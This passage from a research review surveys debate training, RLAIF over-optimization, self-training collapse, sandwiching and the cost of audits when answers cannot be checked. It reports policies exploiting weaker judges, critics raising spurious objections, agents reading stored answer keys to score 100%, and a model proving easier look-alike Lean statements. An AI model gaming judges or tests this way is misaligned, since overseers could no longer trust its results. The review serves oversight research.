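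Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings can support a hypothesis but not establish a law. The two conditions also held or failed together in every pairing, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. It also can't fully separate the effects of the conditions from those of the models' general ability, because the logic puzzles were much harder than the programming problems. The researchers suggest testing both conditions before using debate to assign rewards. But to find out whether the critic is better than the judge, a developer needs answers already known to be right or wrong.

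### Training a policy through debate

Better verdicts on a fixed set of answers don't guarantee better training, because a policy can learn to exploit the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems itself. The policy started slightly below that accuracy but soon overtook it.

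The same policy played both roles, writing a solution as Alice and criticizing it as Bob. Each could reason at length in private, but the judge saw only the visible text. The judge voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes favoured her, Alice received a reward of 0.75 and Bob 0.25. Debate was compared with RLAIF, in which the judge saw only Alice's solution, and with RLVR, which used the true answers for training. The RLAIF and debate runs used the true answers only to measure accuracy.

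Under RLAIF, accuracy rose at first, then fell while the reward kept climbing, which is the pattern of over-optimization. The judge's verdicts also matched correctness less and less closely. The policy had learned to influence the judge with text unrelated to the mathematics. The judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial.

With debate, the judge's verdicts stayed about as accurate for much longer, and the policy's accuracy levelled off near its peak.

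| Training | Peak accuracy on validation problems | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF | 72.6% | Falls while reward rises |
| Debate | 74.7% | Stays near its peak |
| RLVR | 77.3% | Levels off |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between RLAIF and RLVR, since $(74.74-72.63)/(77.30-72.63)\approx0.45$. This performance gap recovered is measured from the RLAIF result, not from the judge's own accuracy. The figure is imprecise because it pools three RLAIF runs and four debate runs with different settings, and uses only one RLVR run. The analysis also treats repeated answers to the same question as independent, which makes the difference look more certain than it is.

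The 2-point improvement in the peak matters less than the stability afterwards, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't have known to stop the RLAIF run at its peak.

Some of this stability may come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate and used only half of each batch to train Alice to write solutions. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, over-optimization depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, and a slower run takes longer to move the same distance. An RLAIF run at the reduced rate would show how much this matters. Slower training wouldn't easily explain the higher peak, though, and another experiment suggests that the debate itself helps.

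In that experiment, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The RLAIF policy began exploiting the judge sooner. Adding a critic helped, and letting Alice reply to the critic helped further, bringing accuracy close to what the normal judge had achieved with a critic alone. The reply had made no difference with the normal judge, presumably because it needed the extra argument less.

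Even so, the debates with the weakened judge were poor. The critic often made unfounded accusations, and the judge often believed them. Alice answered with more forceful language. Kenton and colleagues find the improvement in accuracy encouraging, but not the behaviour behind it.

They also tested whether the game would correct a policy that began with bad instructions. They prompted Alice to give wrong answers, but she learned to ignore this because solving the problem correctly was an easier way to win. This was a mild test, since a prompt is much easier to override than a goal a model acquired in training.

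### Keeping the critic from exploiting the judge

The good results depended on limiting the length of the critic's comments. Kenton and colleagues tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, and penalized comments that ran over. In preliminary experiments without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer comments and won nearly every debate, because the judge tended to favour longer comments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add, in a post with the same title as the paper, that accuracy then collapsed.

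Kenton and colleagues conclude that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge during training unless developers restrict them. A crude restriction such as a word limit prevents some manipulation, but it also stops an honest critic from explaining a subtle error at length.

The reward encourages this behaviour because Bob earns more whenever the judge rejects Alice's answer, whether or not the answer is correct. The standard instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, and he often did early in training, but by the end he rarely conceded. He pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also raised trivial objections to the wording of problems.

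Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that Bob need not be honest, as long as the pressure he puts on Alice's solutions makes them better. He can play a useful role without being right, much as a defence lawyer may argue for a guilty client. After training, a developer keeps only Alice's first response and discards the rest of the debate.

A policy can still learn the right thing when the judge is too harsh. Suppose the judge would give two correct answers 0.9 each and two wrong ones 0.5 each, but an unfair critic lowers every score by 0.4. The correct answers now earn 0.5 and the wrong ones 0.1. If the training algorithm compares each answer with its group's average, the advantages are unchanged, so the policy learns exactly what it would have learned without the unfair criticism. Training suffers when the criticism changes the order of the scores, or pushes them all to zero so that good and bad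 answers score the same.

A further experiment shows that a critic can learn to recognize right answers and still struggle to convince a judge of them. The researchers froze Alice and used the true answers to train Bob in two ways. When they rewarded him for classifying her solutions himself, he learned to do it reasonably well. When they rewarded him for persuading the frozen judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have rarely changed its verdict.

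This second task was harder than ordinary debate because Bob had to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones. It still suggests a limit on debate, because the reward can use only the part of the debaters' knowledge that changes the judge's verdict.

### Why similar experiments disagree

In concurrent work, Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. According to Kenton and colleagues, the policy's solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticisms, and this got worse during training. Both teams found that debate can improve accuracy, but they disagree about whether it protects the judge.

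Kenton and colleagues point to the difficulty of the task. Wells and colleagues used Qwen3-30B-A3B, which could already solve most problems in their easier dataset, and limited its private reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. The judge could also evaluate most solutions correctly from the start. When few errors remain to be found, a critic gains little from getting better at finding them, so manipulation may be the easiest way for it to win more often. In the Gemini experiment, the policy still had much to learn in both roles.

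The word limits probably matter at least as much. Without them, Kenton and colleagues' critic dominated the game too, despite the harder problems and stronger models. The experiments also differ in other ways, including the models, the judge and the training method, so we can't isolate one cause.

Another conflict is over whether the critic needs training at all. Gould, Martin and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment studied this in 2026 without updating any model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 answers and 50 critiques of each answer, and a weaker judge scored every combination. They then imitated training by selecting the answers the judge scored highest and the critiques that lowered those scores most.

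Their method, best-of-$n$ selection, draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If there are $N$ answers ranked from worst (1) to best ($N$), the chance of keeping the answer with rank $k$ is

$$\Big(\frac kN\Big)^n-\Big(\frac{k-1}N\Big)^n .$$

With 50 answers and $n=10$, the judge's favourite has an 18% chance of being chosen, compared with 2% if an answer is picked at random. A larger $n$ simulates more training, and $n$ can differ between the answers and the critiques.

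On programming problems, selecting answers by the judge's score alone made them less accurate, but adding a critic reversed this. Selecting the most damaging critiques brought no significant further gain on programming, formal proofs or logic puzzles. Letting the proposer reply to the critic helped on programming and logic puzzles but hurt on formal proofs, where giving the proposer more room to think worked better than debate.

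This seems to contradict the preliminary experiments of Kenton and colleagues, in which debate with a frozen critic did no better than RLAIF. One likely reason is that best-of-$n$ selection can only choose among answers the model already writes, while reinforcement learning can move the policy towards answers it almost never wrote at first, including ones that get past a particular critic. In the biography experiment of Wu and colleagues, the policy likewise learned to avoid what a frozen critic checked for.

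Selection on one question at a time also can't find a trick that works on every question, as Arcadia Alignment acknowledges. Such tricks may spread quickly in real training. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, the gap between training and validation results grew much more for RLVR than for RLAIF. They suggest this is because a weakness in the judge can be exploited on almost any question, while a mathematical skill helps with only some.

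The selection results aren't strong evidence that training the critic is unnecessary, either. The main experiments used only 28 questions, and the estimates became noisier as selection became stricter. The debaters also couldn't reason privately, so a critic might list several false objections before a real one, giving the judge reason to distrust the critic by then. The frozen critics in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs were separate models, which might have performed badly for reasons other than being frozen. A direct test would train the same policy against two critics that start out identical, one frozen and one still learning.

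### Stronger debaters and human judges

A protocol that works with a slightly weaker judge may fail with a much weaker one. As Elasky and colleagues report, Engels and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, using four games between an overseer and a stronger system: a debate, a social deduction game called mafia, a search for hidden backdoors in code, and a war game. They measured ability with Elo ratings, which are used in chess to predict how often one player will beat another. At a fixed difference in ratings, debate had the highest success rate, but every protocol became less successful as the overseen system grew stronger.

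The scaling study covers *nested* oversight, in which each overseen model then oversees a stronger one. This keeps the gap between each overseer and the model it oversees small, but failures can accumulate. If each step succeeded 90% of the time and failures were independent, all five steps of a five-step chain would succeed only 59% of the time.

Human judges are also biased. Irving and colleagues worried about *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems true. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind. A related problem is *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already thinks. A person who expects an AI system to be right may be inclined to agree with it from the start.

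*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested simple forms of oversight with people who knew that the model was usually but not always right. In one study, 192 participants discussed difficult two-option questions with a version of GPT-4 that answered 75% of them correctly. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both options. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall.

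In the other study, participants researched the model's answers online, and some also received guidance from the model on how to check them. With or without this guidance, participants became more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones. Researching the answers therefore didn't reliably correct a mistaken first impression.

These studies also show why the choice of baseline matters. A person who always agrees with a model that is right 75% of the time scores 75%, so an oversight method has to score higher than that to be useful. Under standard consultancy, the model defends the wrong answer half the time, so always agreeing with it scores only 50%. A method can therefore beat the consultancy baseline and still do worse than trusting the model's own answer.

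Recchia and colleagues found a similar issue when they reanalysed Bowman and colleagues' 2022 experiments, in which people working with a model outperformed both people alone and the model alone. Part of the advantage probably came from people knowing some answers that the model didn't. They could answer those questions themselves and trust the model on the rest, without having to judge its arguments well. That strategy becomes less useful as models learn more.

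Neither study by Recchia and colleagues tested a full debate, in which each side can answer the other. Participants also knew which answer the model favoured. A developer could hide this from the judge, but the judge might still guess it.

### Why every test had an answer key

The accuracy figures in all of these experiments depend on known answers. Without them, Kenton and colleagues would have seen the reward rise under both RLAIF and debate, but not that accuracy had collapsed in one and held steady in the other. They chose mathematics because its answers could be checked, even though debate is meant for tasks where nobody has known answers to check against.

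Debate training needs no answer key. The information about correctness comes from what the debaters and the judge already know, and the judge's verdict determines how much of it reaches the policy. But developers must also choose the word limit, the learning rate, the number of turns and the instructions to each player. With an answer key, they can test which choices keep the judge reliable. Without one, as when training a model to write research plans, they would have to borrow settings that worked in mathematics and hope they still work.

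Mathematics may also be unusually well suited to debate. A wrong calculation contains a definite error, and the debaters can often narrow their dispute to it. A dispute about a research plan might narrow to whether a question is important or an assumption is plausible, and the judge may be no better able to settle that than the original question. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive or flattering arguments to be harder to distinguish from sound ones on such tasks.

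On the other hand, the experiments made judging harder in one way than it has to be in debate, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, not whether the reasoning was. If a critic exposed a mistake in a solution that still reached the right number, the judge would have to work out the answer independently. Finding the mistake would be enough on a task where the goal is sound reasoning.

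For tasks without an answer key, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training with a smaller policy and judge, then measuring the results with a more powerful judge not used in training. This would catch tricks that fool only the weaker judge, but not those that fool both, as happened when Liu, Yu and colleagues' policy misled its gold judge.

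## How can anyone tell whether training worked when answers cannot be checked?

Without an answer key, a developer can see that the reward is rising but not whether correctness is rising with it. In the majority-vote and RLAIF runs where accuracy collapsed, a developer without one would have had no reason to stop training, and no way to pick the best *checkpoint* (a version of the model saved during training) or tell whether another method worked better.

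### Hiding the answers from the method

Researchers usually test these methods on tasks that have known answers, which they hide from the training method and use only to score the result. Kenton and colleagues tested debate this way, and most studies of self-judgement and weak labels use the same design.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by majority vote and another on the true answers, using DAPO, a set of 17,398 mathematics problems. At first the two copies improved about equally fast on separate competition problems. The copy trained by majority vote peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, much as He and colleagues' models did, while the other kept improving. The vote reward jumped upwards at the collapse, so anyone watching only that reward would have thought the model had suddenly improved.

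Answers withheld from training can still influence a reported result. Shafayat and colleagues report that self-training reached 75% of the final performance of training on true answers, but they measured self-training at its peak, which they needed answers to find. Picking the best of many checkpoints can also inflate the score, because some checkpoints score well by chance. In *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), which compares reinforcement-learning methods, choosing the best checkpoint for each benchmark instead of a fixed stopping point added 1.98 points to the baselines and 1.71 to the new methods, and changed the order of several close results.

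The model also must not have access to the answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes agents that scored 100% by reading stored answer keys, when their true pass rate was 68%. Wahi now includes test cases that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score is evidence of cheating.

*Sandwiching* is a related design that involves people. Cotra proposed it in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues developed it in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). The model sits in ability between non-experts, who can't do the task or supervise the model unaided, and experts, who can. The non-experts use an oversight technique to get good work out of the model without the experts' help. The experts then assess the work, and the researchers revise the technique and try again. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to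 people commissioning software they couldn't fully specify or check. It measures success by how close non-expert supervision comes to expert supervision.

Sandwiching tests a technique on people with real misconceptions, which a small model standing in for a person doesn't have. But the experts' verdicts determine which techniques survive each attempt, so ground truth shapes a technique every time it is revised. Nobody can give those verdicts for a model that outperforms every expert.

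### What has to carry over

If a training method works on mathematics problems with the answers hidden, that is evidence that it will work on research plans only if research plans resemble mathematics problems in the ways that made the method work.

There is some reason to expect a judge's mistakes to carry over from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them, because judges have general weaknesses, such as favouring long or confident answers, that a policy can exploit on almost any task. A protocol that resists them in mathematics has passed a relevant test. But a judge of research plans will also have other weaknesses, and its designers won't think to test for the ones they share.

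The policy must also already contain useful information about the task. As with weak labels, this is less certain for tasks that no human does well. But pretraining text includes a lot of expert discussion of good and bad experiments, so a model may have learned more about planning research than its usual outputs reflect.

Training settings chosen on one dataset may not work on another, even within mathematics. Shafayat and colleagues trained the same model with the same method on two datasets. On DAPO, its performance peaked in the first half of the first pass through the data. On the 12,000 training problems of the MATH dataset, it collapsed only after more than two passes, or about 1,500 steps. A developer who chose a stopping point on MATH and used it on DAPO would have kept a collapsed model.

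Failures on tasks with short, definite answers probably carry over to vaguer tasks better than successes do. A method that collapses on definite answers has no obvious reason to work on vague ones, but a method that succeeds may depend on the answers being short and definite. Researchers could test a successful method more rigorously by fixing every setting on one kind of task, running the method once on a very different kind, and only then looking at the answers.

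### Choosing a checkpoint without labels

Developers can detect some training failures without knowing the correct answers. In Shafayat and colleagues' run, the KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply when the model collapsed. Monitoring for such a rise would catch a model that suddenly starts giving the same answer every time, but not the gradual over-optimization that Gao and colleagues measured.

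*Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2025) presents a way to choose a checkpoint from the training log. The method scores each checkpoint by the average reward the model earned on the questions it was least certain about in recent steps. This requires no separate validation questions, but the rewards must reflect correctness, and in the paper they came from known answers. With a majority-vote reward the method could fail badly, because a collapsed model would score highly when its sampled answers agree on hard questions as well as easy ones. Even with correct rewards, the evidence for the method is limited. The models had about a billion parameters or fewer, and when they were trained on grade-school mathematics, the method had the best or joint-best average in 6 of 12 comparisons.

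A few labels help much more. Shafayat and colleagues found that a labelled set 1% the size of DAPO, about 174 problems, was enough to identify when to stop training. With one answer per problem and accuracy around 40%, a sample that size has a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a collapse but not to rank neighbouring checkpoints. *Active* model selection labels only the few questions that best distinguish the candidates. However, *AgentSSL* (2026), a benchmark for agents that build machine-learning systems, still describes selection without a large labelled set as an open challenge.

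Developers can also test the judge instead of the policy. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a judge keeps its preference when two answers swap places, and whether its preferences form a consistent ranking. Across 13 models, these measures had rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.89 with results on two labelled benchmarks. Even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases. Inconsistency is a bad sign, but consistency is only weak evidence of accuracy, since a judge that always prefers the longer answer is perfectly consistent. Showing that the measures track accuracy also required labelled benchmarks.

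### What an audit costs

If a trusted expert can check some answers, a random sample gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on any model's judgement. Suppose the expert checks $n$ randomly chosen answers and finds nothing wrong. If the true error rate were $\theta$, the chance of such a clean result would be $(1-\theta)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$\theta = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

because $\ln 0.05\approx-3$. The developer can then say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about $3/n$.

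| Error rate to rule out | Clean checks needed | Time at one hour per check |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | Under one 40-hour week |
| 1% | 299 | 7.5 weeks |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 75 weeks |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 749 weeks |

These figures are minimums because they assume that the checks find no errors. One error raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, and two raise it to $6.3/n$. A policy with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit in the second row, would pass all 299 checks only 22% of the time. If a coding model sabotaged one change in 10,000, 299 checks would miss the sabotage 97% of the time.

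Comparing two methods can take many labels because the difference in accuracy may be small. Suppose one method produces a policy that is right 80% of the time and the other produces one that is right 82% of the time. With separate random samples, the developer needs about 3,000 labels per policy to reduce the 95% margin of error on the difference to 2 points. Testing both policies on the same questions reduces the number needed if they tend to fail on the same ones.

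An audit of the reward also goes out of date as training continues. In one majority-vote run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the share of rewards that matched the true answers fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within roughly 260 steps, so an audit done at the start would by then have overstated the reward's accuracy.

The calculation requires a random sample, which may not be the best set of problems to label for training. In one study from the same review, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately but not when they chose them at random. Developers therefore can't estimate the error rate from labels chosen for training unless they weight each label according to its chance of selection, as Moya and colleagues do with partial audits.

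### When the auditor makes mistakes

The two-rate formula for verifiers also works for an auditor. If TPR is the share of wrong answers that the auditor flags, and FPR the share of right ones, the share flagged overall is

$$\mathrm{FPR}+(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})\,\theta .$$

With a true error rate of 1%, a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 2%, the auditor flags 2.78% of answers, and 71% of those flags are mistaken. The developer can solve the formula for $\theta$, but needs to know the auditor's error rates very precisely. If the developer believes the FPR is 1% instead of 2%, the estimate becomes 2.3%, and if the developer believes it is 3%, the estimate is negative.

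Second opinions on each flag can remove most false alarms, but missed errors are harder to deal with. If the auditor catches half of all errors and raises no false alarms, a clean audit of $n$ answers bounds the error rate at $6/n$ instead of $3/n$, so doubling the number of checks restores the original bound. But if the auditor never recognizes a certain kind of error, no number of checks will reveal it, and training against a similar judge makes such errors more common.

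Human auditors are far from perfect. Feng and colleagues found that, on complex tasks, people judged about a third of answer pairs inconsistently when the order of the answers changed. Records of correct judgements can also contain errors. In one of Wahi's systems, a corrupted label led an automatic optimizer to delete correct compliance rules so that its output would match the label.

Replacing the expert with a panel of models doesn't solve this. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine language model judges were worth about two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while the expected rate would have been about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

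### Why a weaker judge saves at most half the labels

Since expert checks are expensive, developers would like a cheaper judge to check most answers. But relying on the judge alone can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Models A and B both get those 80 right, and A gets 5 more right while B gets 10 more. Scored against the judge's answers, A gets 95 and B gets 90, because B disagrees with more of the judge's mistakes. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that this reversal happens whenever the models being compared are right everywhere the judge is right.

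A small audit can correct the judge's bias. In *prediction-powered inference*, the judge scores a large set of answers and experts check a small random subset. If the judge passes 86% of the subset but the experts find only 78% correct, the judge's pass rate is 8 points too high. The developer subtracts those 8 points from the judge's pass rate on the large set, so 85% becomes an estimate of 77%. This estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, though a better judge makes it more precise.

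Dorner and colleagues asked how many expert labels this can save. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the judge's pass/fail verdicts and the truth. With unlimited free verdicts, $n$ expert labels become worth at most

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}.$$

When the judge scores answers no more accurately than the evaluated model does its task, $\rho^2$ is provably at most one half, so the judge can at most double the value of the labels.

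Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right. A judge no more accurate than the model makes at least ten mistakes in scoring them. Its verdicts are most useful if it makes exactly ten, by rejecting all ten wrong answers and ten right ones. Half of its rejections are then mistaken, $\rho^2$ is 0.44, and 100 expert labels combined with its verdicts are as useful as 180 labels alone. If the judge instead accepts every answer, it also makes ten mistakes and is right 90% of the time, but its verdicts add no information. As the model improves, the best-case gain approaches but never exceeds a factor of two.

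The theorem covers pass/fail scores, expert labels on a uniformly random sample, and unbiased estimates. The judge must also do better than chance, since the developer could reverse the verdicts of one that was usually wrong. The main condition concerns how well the judge checks answers, so a judge that is worse at the task but better at checking it can escape the limit. By the same calculation, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can at best multiply the value of the labels by 3, and one that makes a tenth as many can at best multiply it by 11.

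In practice, savings were usually smaller than the limit. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbot responses, the savings factor exceeded two only when the leading models of the time judged much weaker ones. Using the judge's confidence instead of a yes-or-no verdict helped in one test, but the factor stayed below two for the strongest models.

Later work has mostly looked for modest savings that this result still allows. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes assigning more human reviews to the kinds of answer on which the judge is less informative, which saves up to 12.9% of the reviews compared with spreading them evenly. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) uses the results so far to choose which models people compare next, and proves that people have to keep sampling throughout. Their work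 would be unnecessary if the judge were known to be perfect, but establishing that requires human labels.

### Assuming only bounds on the judge's errors

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that the estimate be unbiased. Its method needs only a range, not an exact value, for each of the judge's true positive and false positive rates.

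Suppose a judge flags 12% of a large set of answers. If its TPR is between 70% and 90% and its FPR is between 2% and 6%, the flagging formula gives a true error rate between 7% and 15%. The method then adds a small set of human labels and finds the error rate, TPR and FPR within these ranges that make all the observed labels most probable. The ranges stop a small, unrepresentative human sample from pulling the estimate to an implausible value.

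The ranges come from the same human labels. Shen and colleagues use 75% intervals, so each has a 25% chance of missing the true value. If a fixed assumption about the judge is wrong, more data won't remove the resulting bias. When errors are rare, nearly all the danger comes from getting the FPR wrong. At a 1% error rate, a mistake about the FPR shifts the estimate 99 times as much as an equal mistake about the TPR.

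In tests on toxic comments and unsafe responses, the method reduced the average squared error of the estimate by up to about 9%. A version that groups answers by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%, with the largest reductions when human labels were scarce. These gains could be useful, but the judges in the main tests were at least about 10 times the size of the models they assessed, so the tests don't show how much the method would help when the policy is stronger than the judge. The method also still needs an answer key for a sample of the answers.

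### The 722 manuscripts

Only some of the new mathematical results in a recent OpenAI release come with a check. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many of which include proofs in Lean (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, October 2026). OpenAI cautions that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, according to *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, October 2026).

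Lean verifies whether each formalized proof establishes its formal statement, no matter how much better the model is at mathematics than its readers. Mathematicians have to check the rest. If they checked 60 of these unformalized results at random and found no errors, they could conclude that fewer than about 5% were wrong, but not which ones. But they won't choose at random, because a claimed case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, will attract experts long before an obscure inequality does. Nor can anyone assume that the unformalized results are as reliable as the formalized ones, since a false result can't be formalized successfully and would end up in the unformalized group.

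People still have to check that each formal statement expresses the intended theorem. For example, Lean's subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that subtracting 5 from some number other than 5 leaves 0, which is false in ordinary arithmetic. The proof is valid, but the statement doesn't mean what a reader would expect. Such errors are harder to spot when a theorem depends on long chains of definitions, any of which could be slightly wrong.

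Reading a statement and its definitions is still usually much less work than checking the whole proof, so formalization makes an audit easier but doesn't remove the need for one. If people fix the statement in advance, the model can succeed only by proving it. If the model writes both the statement and the proof, and training rewards it whenever Lean accepts the result, it can also succeed by choosing a statement that looks like the theorem but is easier to prove.
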